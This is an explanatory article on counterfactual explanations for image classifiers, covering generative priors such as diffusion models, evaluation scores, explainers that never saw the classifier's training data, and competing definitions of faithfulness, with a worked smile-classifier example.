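# Can a Counterfactual Explainer That Never Saw a Classifier's Training Data Explain It Faithfully?

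## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why does it need a generative model?

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a changed version of the input that the classifier labels differently. Suppose a neural network labels photographs of faces as "smile" or "no smile", and it labels a picture of a woman with a neutral expression "no smile". To show what in the picture that label depends on, a counterfactual explainer returns the same photograph with only the corners of her mouth turned up. The network labels this second picture "smile", and the difference between the two pictures explains its original decision.

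The network under study is the target classifier, the changed picture is the counterfactual, and the explainer is the whole procedure that turns the original picture into the changed one. The smile case is a standard test. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) used it to introduce DiME, the first explainer built on a diffusion model (a type of image generator, described below). The faces came from CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" or "young".

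A more common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. But a hot spot over the mouth doesn't show whether the network responds to the curve of the lips, visible teeth or lipstick. A good counterfactual can show which of these it responds to.

### The objective

Counterfactual explanations began with tabular data, where they are easier to get right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) set out to explain automated decisions to the people affected, without requiring them to understand the model's internals. In the classic example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have lent the money if they had earned £45,000. This explanation describes the model and makes no claim about the world. If someone trusts a person only because that person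 is a Capricorn, then "you would not have trusted them if they were not a Capricorn" correctly explains the trust, even though the belief behind it is silly.

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original input is x, the candidate counterfactual is x′, f is the classifier with its weights frozen, and y′ is the output the user wants to see instead. The squared term is a loss that is zero when the classifier's output on x′ equals y′ and grows as the two move apart. The function d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets how much the loss counts against that distance. Unless f(x′) equals y′, raising λ can make the first term arbitrarily large, so only an x′ that reaches the target can minimise the objective. In practice, the explainer solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until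 the output is close enough to y′. This reverses the usual training procedure, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights while the data stay fixed.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice, dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in a dataset, and adding up the results. This measures each change relative to how much people vary in that feature. Summing absolute rather than squared changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

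They tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For one black student with a below-average prediction, the counterfactual raised the exam score from 28 to about 33 and changed the student's race to white. So the prediction depended on race. (The reverse inference fails. A counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on.)

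The same experiment also produced invalid values for race. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the unconstrained search returned values like 0.3 and −0.4. The fix was to run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keep whichever result was closer to the original.

### Why searching in pixels fails

There is no such simple remedy for images. A CelebA face at the usual resolution of 128 × 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and almost every such list gives an image that shows nothing recognizable. Nobody can write down a rule that separates the lists that give faces from the rest.

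An explainer could apply the formula to the pixels anyway. The gradient of the classifier's output shows which way to change each of the 49,152 numbers to raise the "smile" score. If the optimiser changes all of them by an amount too small to see, the effects add up and the decision flips. This solves the formula very well because the distance stays tiny, but a person who compares the two pictures learns nothing because they look the same.

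This is an adversarial change, which researchers had studied for years as a way to attack classifiers. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest class-changing perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They added that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images would need more research before anyone could rely on them.

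The trouble arises partly because real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all pixel combinations, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training examples lie on this sheet and barely constrain how the classifier behaves off it, so the nearest place where the decision flips is often just off the sheet. For this reason, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *LeapFactual* that too much emphasis on similarity to the original produces adversarial examples.

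*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by their probability density under the true data distribution, p_data. Both lie within some distance δ of the original, and the classifier gives the wanted class the highest probability for both. A counterfactual must also have a density of at least some threshold ε under p_data, whereas an adversarial example's density is below ε. Because p_data is unknown, Vaeth and colleagues substitute p_gen, a distribution that a generative model has learned from example images. A model used this way is called a generative prior, and how well it approximates p_data depends on which images it learned from.

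Khorram and Li (2022) measured this difference on handwritten digits in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*. They compared a standard adversarial attack with their own explainer, which searches through a generative model. Both changed the classifier's prediction almost every time (99.8% and 99.9%). They also compared the images by FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones (lower is better). The attack's images scored 203, the explainer's scored 23, and real digits scored 8.

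### What the generative model does

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The space of all codes is the latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also keeps the codes packed together, so that a code drawn at random usually decodes into something plausible.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random codes into images and a second network that learns to tell these images from real photographs. The two networks improve by competing, so "adversarial" here refers to that competition and is unrelated to adversarial changes. A GAN normally has no encoder, so editing a given photograph first requires finding a code that reproduces it.

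With either kind of model, the explainer can search over codes instead of pixels. If g is the generator and z′ a latent code, the problem becomes:

minimise over z′:  λ · L(f(g(z′)), y′) + d(x, g(z′))

This is the old objective with g(z′) in place of x′ and a general classification loss L in place of the squared term. Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, and most generators cannot easily produce faint static spread over a face.

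Searching an autoencoder's latent space does not always prevent adversarial changes. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) followed the classifier's gradient through the latent space of a strong autoencoder and still got only imperceptible, adversarial changes, probably because an autoencoder built for near-perfect reconstruction can also reproduce faint noise. The changes became more meaningful once they ran a diffusion model in the same latent space.

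A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the computer mixes random noise ε into an image x:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step t grows, α_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so z_t goes from almost clean to pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise in z_t. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Flow matching, a newer, related method, learns a velocity field that turns noise into images. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe a rapid shift in the field from GANs and VAEs to diffusion models and flow matching in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*.

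An explainer does not start from pure noise, since it has a particular face to preserve. DiME adds noise to the original up to step 60 of 200, which wipes out detail but leaves the layout of the face, and then denoises from there. Left to itself the model would restore a face much like the first one. The classifier comes in through guidance, a correction at every step:

z_(t−1) is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · ∇L and variance Σ(z_t)

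The denoising network supplies μ, its estimate of a slightly cleaner image, and Σ, the uncertainty of that estimate. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and the minus sign moves the image the other way. The loss again combines a classification term with terms for distance from the original, so guidance in effect minimizes Wachter and colleagues' objective in small steps. Jeanneret and colleagues also keep the rising λ. They try a classification weight of 8, then 10, then 15, and record a failure if the decision still has not flipped.

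The target classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is unreliable, sometimes enough to bring back the adversarial changes. At each denoising step, the explainer therefore estimates the clean image and computes the classifier's gradient on that estimate. DiME runs all the remaining denoising steps to make each estimate, which is slow. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes each estimate in one step, confines the edits to regions where the classifier's gradient is large, and runs more than thirty times faster.

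### How researchers score the results

Papers in this field mostly report the same kinds of scores. The table shows the scores Guo and colleagues list for the 2022 method and their own, using the smile classifier on CelebA.

| Score | Meant to measure | Better | DiME | MaskDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Validity: the decision does change | Higher | 97.2% | 100% |
| FID | Realism | Lower | 3.17 | 0.71 |
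| sFID | Realism, with less credit for untouched pixels | Lower | 4.89 | 3.29 |
| Face verification accuracy | Identity kept | Higher | 98.3% | 100% |
| Mean number of attributes changed | Sparsity | Lower | 3.72 | 2.78 |
| Correlation difference | Attributes vary together as in the data | Lower | 2.30 | 2.41 |
| COUT | Validity and sparsity together | Higher | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the explainer finds a valid counterfactual.

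FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the means and covariances of the features that Inception, a standard image network, computes for the original images and the counterfactuals. It describes whole sets of images, so it cannot be used to assess a single picture. It is also biased toward explainers that change little, since one that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. The split version, sFID, reduces this bias by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the data with untouched images from the other half. Any method can still trade realism against other scores by editing more or less, so *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on explaining deepfake detectors, compares whole curves over a range of editing strengths.

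For face verification accuracy, a face-recognition network compares each original with its counterfactual. If the cosine similarity of their features exceeds 0.5, the pair counts as the same person.

The number of attributes changed is measured with another network, the "oracle", which predicts all 40 CelebA attributes. The score is the average number of its predictions that switch between original and counterfactual. Lower scores are treated as better, which can penalise a faithful explainer. If the smile classifier has learned a link between smiling and make-up, a faithful counterfactual would change the make-up too, and so raise the score. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that the metric gives a false sense of security and proposed the correlation difference instead. This takes the correlations between changes in smiling and changes in every other attribute, once across the originals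 and once across the counterfactuals, and adds up the absolute differences. But it still judges counterfactuals by how well they match the data, and a classifier that relies on make-up more than the data would suggest, or ignores it, ought to produce counterfactuals that depart from those correlations.

Khorram and Li introduced the COUT (counterfactual transition) score. It ranks the pixels by how much they changed and copies them in batches from the counterfactual into the original, most changed first. After each batch it records the classifier's output for the old class and the new one, which gives a curve for each class. The score is the area under the new class's curve minus the area under the old one's, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is high when copying only a few pixels produces most of the change in the classifier's output.

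None of these scores measures faithfulness, meaning how correctly the counterfactual shows what the target classifier responds to. FID, face verification and the two attribute scores come from other networks. The flip rate uses the target classifier, but an adversarial attack maximises it. COUT uses the classifier at every step, but an attack can score well on it too. In Khorram and Li's digit experiment, the attack scored 0.47, while two older explainers scored −0.25 and −0.56. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) treats its own variant of COUT as a measure of efficiency, to be read alongside separate checks on robustness and realism. Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is seldom a right answer to compare with, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

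High realism scores can distract from the goal of explaining the classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that revealing the features a classifier uses matters more than making a counterfactual look good. They also point out that a realistic image can still be adversarial in effect, because a classifier's output has accidental local fluctuations even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will find them.

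The generative model solves one problem but creates another, because the picture now depends on both models when we only want to explain the classifier. The classifier's gradient pushed the picture towards "smile", but the generator redrew whatever the noise had wiped out, based on the faces it was trained on. If the woman's cheeks rise and her eyes narrow along with her mouth, the classifier may respond to cheeks and eyes, or the generator's training data may have contained hardly any smiles without those changes.

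## What does it mean that the explainer never saw the training data?

DiME's diffusion model and the smile classifier it helps to explain were both trained on CelebA. The diffusion model is therefore an own-data generator, a generative prior trained on the target classifier's training data, whereas an outside generator is trained on other data.

Several papers since 2020 claim some independence from the classifier's data, but they don't all use the same definition. The generator is only one part of an explainer, and the other parts may need data too. "Other data" is also vague, since it could mean a second batch of the same photographs or a large part of the public web.

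### Where training data gets in

Even Wachter and colleagues' method for tabular data needs a dataset to work out how much each feature typically varies. An image explainer can depend on training data in more ways.

The generator is the most obvious part of an explainer that might have seen the training data. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020) presented a GAN that gradually exaggerates a class in a picture. In 2021, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues objected in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* that this GAN learns from the same images as the classifier, which limits where it can be used. Their explainer, DiVE, searches the latent space of a VAE.

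Some explainers use a second classifier to help. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced DVCE, which combines a diffusion model with a robust classifier, one trained to withstand adversarial changes. The robust classifier's gradients are less noisy than the target classifier's, and they steer the search towards changes that people can see. The diffusion model, the robust classifier and the classifiers that DVCE explains were all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Farid and colleagues found that the target classifier had only a limited effect on DVCE's pictures, so the robust classifier's role can't be ignored.

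Training data can also reach an explainer less visibly, through text tokens. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built an explainer called TIME on Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. They keep the model's weights fixed and add new tokens, which are learned lists of numbers that stand in for words in the prompt. TIME learns context tokens, which capture the general look of the dataset, from the classifier's complete training set, without labels. It learns class tokens, which capture what the classifier associates with each class, from the images that the classifier puts in that class. In a test on 1,000 faces, replacing the context tokens with a generic description reduced the share of decisions that TIME flipped from 92.9% to 73.9%.

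An explainer may also use a distilled copy of the classifier, a smaller network that imitates it. In *Global Counterfactual Directions* (GCD), Sobieski and Biecek (2024) make many slight variations of one source picture, record the classifier's score for each, and train a five-layer network to predict the scores. This network only has to be accurate near that one picture, whereas a copy that had to be accurate more widely could need the entire training set. When they repeated the procedure with five different source pictures, the flip rate for "age" stayed at about 96%.

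Someone also has to choose the explainer's settings. Farid and colleagues chose those for their explainer, LDCE, mostly using 10 to 20 examples. One version, LDCE-cls, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and the other, LDCE-txt, uses a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. In LDCE-txt, the weight on staying close to the original is 1.2 for ImageNet and 3.3 for faces, so the examples for each presumably came from that dataset. Rodríguez and colleagues chose DiVE's settings on the training set itself.

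The pictures to be explained usually come from a part of the classifier's dataset that the classifier did not train on. This is hard to object to, since anyone who wants an explanation has to supply a picture, but success on such pictures is weak evidence of success on pictures from elsewhere. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoided this issue by explaining 200 faces generated by a GAN. They studied how six attributes, such as blond hair and baldness, affect a classifier of attractiveness. But they trained the helper network that recognised those attributes on CelebA, which was also the attractiveness classifier's training set.

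In the table below, "own" means data from the target classifier's dataset.

| Explainer | Generator | Helper classifier | Text tokens | Copy of the classifier | Images for tuning and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Own | None | None | None | Own |
| DiVE | Own for faces; different letters in one test | None | None | None | Own |
| DVCE | Own | Own | None | None | Own |
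| TIME | Web-scale | None | Own (complete training set) | None | Own |
| LDCE-cls | Own | None | None | None | Own (10–20 for tuning) |
| LDCE-txt | Web-scale | None | None (fixed prompts) | None | Mostly own (10–20 for tuning) |
| GCD | Other faces for CelebA-HQ; own for CelebA and chest X-rays | None | None | One source picture | Own |
| Alipour and colleagues | Pretrained GAN, training set not named | Own | None | None | Generated faces |

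LDCE-txt has the cleanest row. GCD comes close when it explains the CelebA-HQ classifier, but not in its other experiments.

### How different is the other data?

In the weakest form of independence, the generator is trained on different samples from the same distribution. A hospital could train a classifier on half of its X-rays and a generator on the other half. The generator then can't have memorised the classifier's training images, but little else changes. If one scanner leaves a mark on its images and is mostly used for very ill patients, both halves contain the link between mark and illness, and both networks can learn it.

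Two networks can therefore share training images without sharing the correlations in their training sets. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a version of CelebA in which the men smile and the women don't, but they did not train DiVE's VAE on that version. The two networks presumably trained on many of the same photographs, but smiling depended on gender only in the classifier's data. Someone checking whether the classifier uses gender arguably gets more useful independence from this than the hospital gets from splitting its X-rays.

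A stronger form uses another dataset of the same kind. To explain classifiers trained on CelebA-HQ (30,000 celebrity faces at higher resolution), Sobieski and Biecek used a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of faces from Flickr. Both datasets contain sharp, well-framed portraits, but of different people, so make-up, age and expression may be correlated differently. They chose FFHQ partly for convenience, because a generator of the right type had been published for it but not for CelebA-HQ.

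The gap can be much wider. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) paired a GAN that generates CelebA-HQ faces with a facial expression classifier trained on FER 2013, a set of small greyscale images. The GAN produced 512 × 512 pixel colour images, which the program had to shrink and convert to greyscale before the classifier could process them.

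For DiVE's own test of this kind, Rodríguez and colleagues generated 100,000 small black-and-white images of letters, using 48 characters and more than 1,000 fonts. They assigned different fonts to different letters so that the classifier could learn a false link, then trained the VAE on some letters and produced counterfactuals for others. DiVE still found informative counterfactuals. But one program drew all the images, so the VAE had been trained on very similar strokes and fonts. Moving from one hospital's X-rays to another's might be harder.

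Some explainers use a general generator trained on pictures and captions from across the web. Farid and colleagues used the same generator to explain classifiers of faces, flowers, pets and ImageNet objects. It may not be the most independent choice, even though it wasn't built for any of these tasks.

### Does web-scale data already contain the classifier's images?

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The photographs in ImageNet and CelebA also came from the web, so some of them could easily be in LAION too. Farid and colleagues mark LDCE-txt's diffusion model as "not trained on ImageNet". This is true in the sense that ImageNet was not one of its training datasets, but they don't report checking whether its training images included any from ImageNet.

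Searching the two collections for duplicates would be laborious but straightforward. An image network can turn every picture into a list of features, and pictures with nearly identical lists are probably duplicates. Without such a count, the overlap in these experiments is unknown. It is easier to be confident that an FFHQ generator never saw the classifier's training data, because it learned from one known collection of faces.

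In Farid and colleagues' pet experiment, overlap is likely for a different reason. The classifier is OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images with captions and can name breeds without training on the pet dataset. Its developers trained it mainly on LAION, so the classifier and the generator probably learned from many of the same pictures, even if none came from the pet dataset.

Removing duplicates would not rule out training on similar images, either. Farid and colleagues observe that LDCE-txt can alter the shape of flower petals without explicit training on such data, but Stable Diffusion was surely trained on many images of roses, whether or not those included the ones in the Oxford Flowers dataset.

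Accidental overlap between the generator's training data and the classifier's does no harm if the user just doesn't have the classifier's data, because the explainer still runs. Overlap matters more if the experiment is meant to show that a generator can explain a classifier whose images it has never seen. LAION may contain the celebrity faces used in a test, but it is very unlikely to contain X-rays that never left a hospital, so a good result on the faces is weak evidence that the explainer would work on the X-rays.

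An explainer that never saw the classifier's training images can still add class information that did not come from the classifier. Augustin and colleagues argue that, ideally, everything class-specific in an explanation should come from the classifier under study. They therefore chose a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's images without the labels, though their robust helper model was trained with class labels. LDCE-txt, by contrast, uses a generator trained on outside images but gives it a prompt such as "a photo of a smiling person". What the generator has learned about smiling then helps determine which parts of the classifier's gradient are kept.

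### Who did it first?

The priority claims contradict each other only as long as "independent" has no fixed meaning.

Rodríguez and colleagues wrote in 2021 that DiVE's VAE need not learn from the classifier's dataset, and the letter experiment supports this. But they also describe training the VAE as a way to approximate the distribution that the classifier learned from, and in the CelebA comparisons the VAE and the classifier learned from the same dataset.

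In the same year, *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) went further and assumed access only to the trained classifier, without its training data or a pretrained generator. Its explainer, DISC, can run under those conditions, but to keep its images realistic it needs either an extra network trained alongside the classifier to predict the classifier's errors, or a classifier designed from the start to measure its own uncertainty. Both are trained on the classifier's training data, so a user with an ordinary finished classifier would have to go back to that data or do without the realism check.

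Alipour and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method can use generators pretrained on any dataset. That holds for the generator, but their experiment also needed the attribute network trained on CelebA.

Farid and colleagues then called LDCE-txt the only method with no component trained on the target classifier's data, and said that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had offered this. Their comparison on CelebA-HQ lists DiVE among the methods that require access to the classifier's training data distribution. DiVE did have that access when it ran on faces, but the letter experiment two years earlier conflicts with the claim that DiVE requires it. Farid and colleagues' claim about their own method also covers only LDCE-txt, because LDCE-cls explains an ImageNet classifier with an ImageNet generator.

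The 2020 work with CelebA-HQ faces and the FER 2013 classifier came before all of these, if only the generator counts and the output needn't be a counterfactual. It synthesised exemplars, pictures typical of what the classifier labels "happy" or "neutral", rather than editing a given photograph. Among counterfactual methods, DiVE has the better claim to the idea of an outside generator, and LDCE-txt to a working photograph explainer whose trained parts all come from outside, if we ignore the unmeasured overlap with LAION.

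### Why anyone wants this

Privacy is the most commonly cited reason an explainer can't use the training data. Farid et al. and Thiagarajan et al. both consider cases where privacy rules prevent access to it. A hospital may be willing to share a diagnostic classifier but not its patients' scans.

Unfortunately, medicine is also where there is the least evidence that outside generators work. Farid and colleagues warn that general models may do worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. To explain a chest X-ray classifier, Sobieski and Biecek trained a new generator on CheXpert, the classifier's own dataset of about 200,000 images. They could do so because CheXpert, unlike the hospital's scans, is available to researchers.

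Owners also keep models private for commercial reasons. Sobieski and Biecek mention models available only through an API, an online interface that accepts an input and returns an output. An outside auditor may have only this kind of access. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020), which uses a GAN to audit classifiers, assumes that access to the audited model should be minimal. But it trains an attribute classifier on annotated training images, which an auditor with no help from the owner wouldn't have.

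The other common argument concerns the computation needed for training. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trains a GAN with the classifier built into the training, so each new classifier needs a new GAN. Augustin and colleagues consider this too much computation to be practical for large models. Jeanneret and colleagues say that DiVE, DiME and two similar explainers take days to train, while TIME takes hours. They add that a generator may perform poorly if the dataset is small.

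Reusing a generator saves training work whether or not it was trained on the classifier's data. DVCE applied an existing ImageNet diffusion model to several ImageNet classifiers without retraining it, which saved just as much work even though the generator and classifiers shared training data. Explainers with ready-made generators can still need some training for each classifier. TIME has to learn new class tokens, and GCD has to train a new copy.

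Not everyone considers independence desirable. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* argues that an explanation should depend on the data as well as the classifier, because unrealistic pictures are of little use to a physician, for example. An outside generator partly addresses this concern because it has also learned from real pictures, though they may not be pictures of the patients this classifier will see.

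### Missing data and missing gradients

Whether an explainer has the training data is separate from whether it has access to the model's internals. A white-box explainer uses the classifier's gradients, which normally requires the weights, while a black-box explainer uses only inputs and outputs. Either kind may or may not need the training data.

| | Needs gradients | Needs only outputs |
|---|---|---|
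| Some part trained on the classifier's dataset | Progressive Exaggeration, DiVE on faces, DVCE, LDCE-cls | TIME, GCD on CelebA and chest X-rays |
| No part trained on it | DiVE on letters, LDCE-txt | GCD on CelebA-HQ, apart from its source picture |

When a company publishes a model's weights but not its data, outsiders can use only the options in the lower left cell. If the company offers only an API, they are limited to the lower right cell, which has far fewer options.

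TIME shows how different the two problems are. Jeanneret and colleagues recommend black-box access partly for privacy, especially in medicine, because gradients can leak information about a model's training data. Yet whoever runs TIME needs the complete set of training images. TIME could suit a hospital that holds the scans and queries a vendor's model, but an auditor without the scans could not use it. With LDCE-txt, the auditor would need the classifier's weights but no training images beyond the few used for tuning.

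Calling a classifier a "black box" doesn't establish that the explainer uses only its outputs, because many papers use the phrase for any model whose reasoning people can't follow. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* calls its target classifier a black box in this sense. *DISSECT* (2021), which uses that method as a baseline, writes out the method's training objective, in which one term compares the requested change with the classifier's output on the generated picture. Training the generator on that term in the usual way requires passing gradients back through the classifier. Alipour and colleagues' explainer needs the attractiveness classifier only to label finished pictures, but the network that proposes the edits learns through the gradients of the attribute classifier.

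Even black-box explainers differ in how much of the classifier's output they need. TIME can work with labels alone, because it uses the classifier only to sort training images by predicted class. GCD's copy learns from the classifier's numerical scores. An API that returned only "smile" or "no smile" would give the copy far less to learn from, because most slight variations of one face would get the same answer.

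## When is a counterfactual faithful to the classifier?

Validity does not guarantee faithfulness, because very different changes can flip the same decision. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to read handwritten digits and used three explainers to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method, which only keeps the counterfactual close to the original, produced a picture that still looks like the 9. An explainer that favors confident predictions produced something like an adversarial example. The third, which searches the latent space of a VAE, produced a much more plausible 7. The network labelled all three pictures "7" with very high probability.

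The third picture, which most people would pick, may reflect what the VAE has learned about 7s rather than what the network has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues write that the VAE "introduces friction".

(The literature's vocabulary is a trap here. Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement with the classifier's output, which every valid counterfactual has by construction. Bender and colleagues use the same word for something close to faithfulness.)

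### Two definitions

Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility and faithfulness in parallel. If y′ is the target class and θ stands for the classifier's weights, then:

plausible: x′ is a draw from p(x | y′)

faithful: x′ is a draw from p_θ(x | y′)

The first distribution is the true distribution of images in the class. The second is the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. If a network represents a 7 as a smear, then a smear is the faithful counterfactual, even if it looks bad.

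An ordinary classifier doesn't output p_θ(x | y′), so Altmeyer and colleagues construct it from the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities. They treat an image as likely in proportion to exp(logit). To draw samples, they start from a random image and repeatedly move it up the logit's gradient, adding a little fresh noise each time. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is then its average distance from these samples. (They also built an explainer on this idea, which needs no separate generator.)

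On this view, an implausible counterfactual indicates a problem with the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the classifier rather than the explainer. The method generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the classifier when they differ from real examples of the target class. This made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible by the paper's measure.

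A weakness of the definition is that training a network to classify does not determine p_θ(x | y′). The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class logits, so adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves every prediction unchanged but changes which images count as likely. Two classifiers could therefore make the same predictions on every possible image and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals. That may be acceptable for studying what a network has learned, but it is odd for explaining a decision.

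Bender and colleagues start from the decision instead. In their 2025 paper they ask for a change that is plausible in practice and to which the classifier responds strongly. Their October 2026 paper turns this into three conditions. The counterfactual must be a realistic image. Its realistic near neighbours must also receive the new class, which rules out a flip that depends on one lucky spot. And the change must point the same way as the classifier's main direction of decision:

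|cos(x − x′, w)| ≈ 1

Here w is the dominant normal of the decision boundary near x, the direction that crosses it most directly. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real photographs, so Bender and colleagues use proxy measurements.

The two definitions disagree about the smear. It is faithful for Altmeyer and colleagues and fails the first of Bender and colleagues' conditions.

### A worked example

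Suppose a smile classifier depends on a face only through a few features, each running from 0 to 1. Let s be the smile, c the amount of make-up (cosmetics) and g the presence of glasses. The logit for "smile" is

2s + c − 2

and the classifier answers "smile" once this reaches zero. Make-up is a shortcut, and glasses play no part. The face we want to explain has s = c = g = 0, so its logit is −2.

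The gradient of the logit is (2, 1, 0), so the shortest path to the boundary raises s and c in a two-to-one ratio and ends at s = 0.8 and c = 0.4.

Now suppose the explainer uses a generator trained only on people without make-up. It can't vary c, so the search can change the classifier's output only through the smile, and it ends at s = 1. If the generator is instead trained on an optician's advertisements, in which nobody wears make-up and everyone who smiles wears glasses, the search ends at s = 1 and g = 1.

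| What the generator can do | s | c | g | Distance from the original | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary all the features separately | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Not vary make-up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Not vary make-up, and add glasses to every smile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

All of these counterfactuals are valid. The glasses from the optician's generator are an addition, a change that the classifier doesn't respond to. This is fairly easy to expose, because the logit stays at zero when the glasses are removed. The generator can't produce an image without them, since it has never seen a smile without glasses, but pasting the original eyes back in would work.

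Both restricted generators also make an omission, since neither picture shows that make-up matters. Every image they can produce has c = 0, and on those images the logit is just 2s − 2. A classifier that ignored make-up, or weighted it a hundred times more heavily, would give the same answers on these images, so no number of queries on them can tell the classifiers apart. Someone looking at the picture can at least see an addition and question it.

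The counterfactual s = 1 is still true to the classifier, because a full smile does flip the decision. A search without a generator would also return it if the distance summed absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, because a change of 1 is smaller than 0.8 + 0.4. Bender and colleagues would also find it easier to understand, since they prefer one pronounced change to a mixture of faint ones. But a search without a generator also lets the user ask what happens if the smile stays at 0.8 and only the make-up changes. A generator that can't draw make-up can't show that case.

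Asking for several counterfactuals, each with one feature changed, does not fully solve this either. Make-up alone would have to reach c = 2 to flip this face, which is twice its maximum. Bender and colleagues had a similar problem with a hair-colour classifier that had also learned to rely on sex. When they changed only one of the two, the other still favoured the old class, and the decision flipped about half the time.

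How do the definitions cope with the example? The cosine falls for both the omission and the addition, but 0.89 looks reassuringly high for a picture that hides a shortcut. It gets worse if someone lets the generator's own images stand in for "realistic images". The make-up component of w then drops out, because no realistic image has any make-up, and the cosine for s = 1 rises to a perfect 1. The counterfactual with glasses also scores 1 when its own generator is the judge. (All the counterfactuals in the table fail the condition about neighbours, since they sit exactly on the boundary, but going slightly further in the same direction fixes that.)

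Altmeyer and colleagues' definition gives different results. All the counterfactuals in the table have a logit of zero, so they are equally likely under p_θ, but they are not all equally far from the samples. With squared distances, which are easy to work out by hand, the nearest flip scores 0.54 and both of the others score 0.94. The score penalises the missing make-up but not the extra glasses, because glasses don't affect the classifier's output. Its samples therefore contain them in every amount from 0 to 1, and a face with glasses is no further from the samples than a face without.

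### Whatever the generator cannot vary disappears

The same thing happens in any explainer that follows the classifier's gradient through a latent space. Call the generator G (g is taken), so that a code z produces the image x = G(z). Let J be the generator's Jacobian, the table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule,

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇_x f

A small step of size η along this gradient then changes the image by approximately

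Δx ≈ η · J Jᵀ ∇_x f

The explainer uses the classifier's gradient, ∇_x f, only in the filtered form J Jᵀ ∇_x f. Each column of J is a direction in which the generator can change the image, and the filter removes any part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all the columns.

In the example, the generator without make-up has a J with the single column (1, 0, 0) for the smile. The filter turns (2, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 0), which removes make-up, a feature the classifier uses. A step of η = 0.5 then gives s = 1. The optician's generator has the column (1, 0, 1), so the filter gives (2, 0, 2), which also removes make-up and adds glasses, a feature the classifier doesn't use. The same step then produces the smile with the glasses.

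Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, derived this formula to explain why latent search works so well. Adversarial changes mostly point away from the sheet of real images, and a well-trained generator hardly varies in those directions, so the filter removes them. They tested this on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where they could measure the distance to the true data exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for ordinary gradient steps and 0.01 for latent steps. Bender and colleagues rely on the same effect when they pass the gradient back through a diffusion model's denoising steps.

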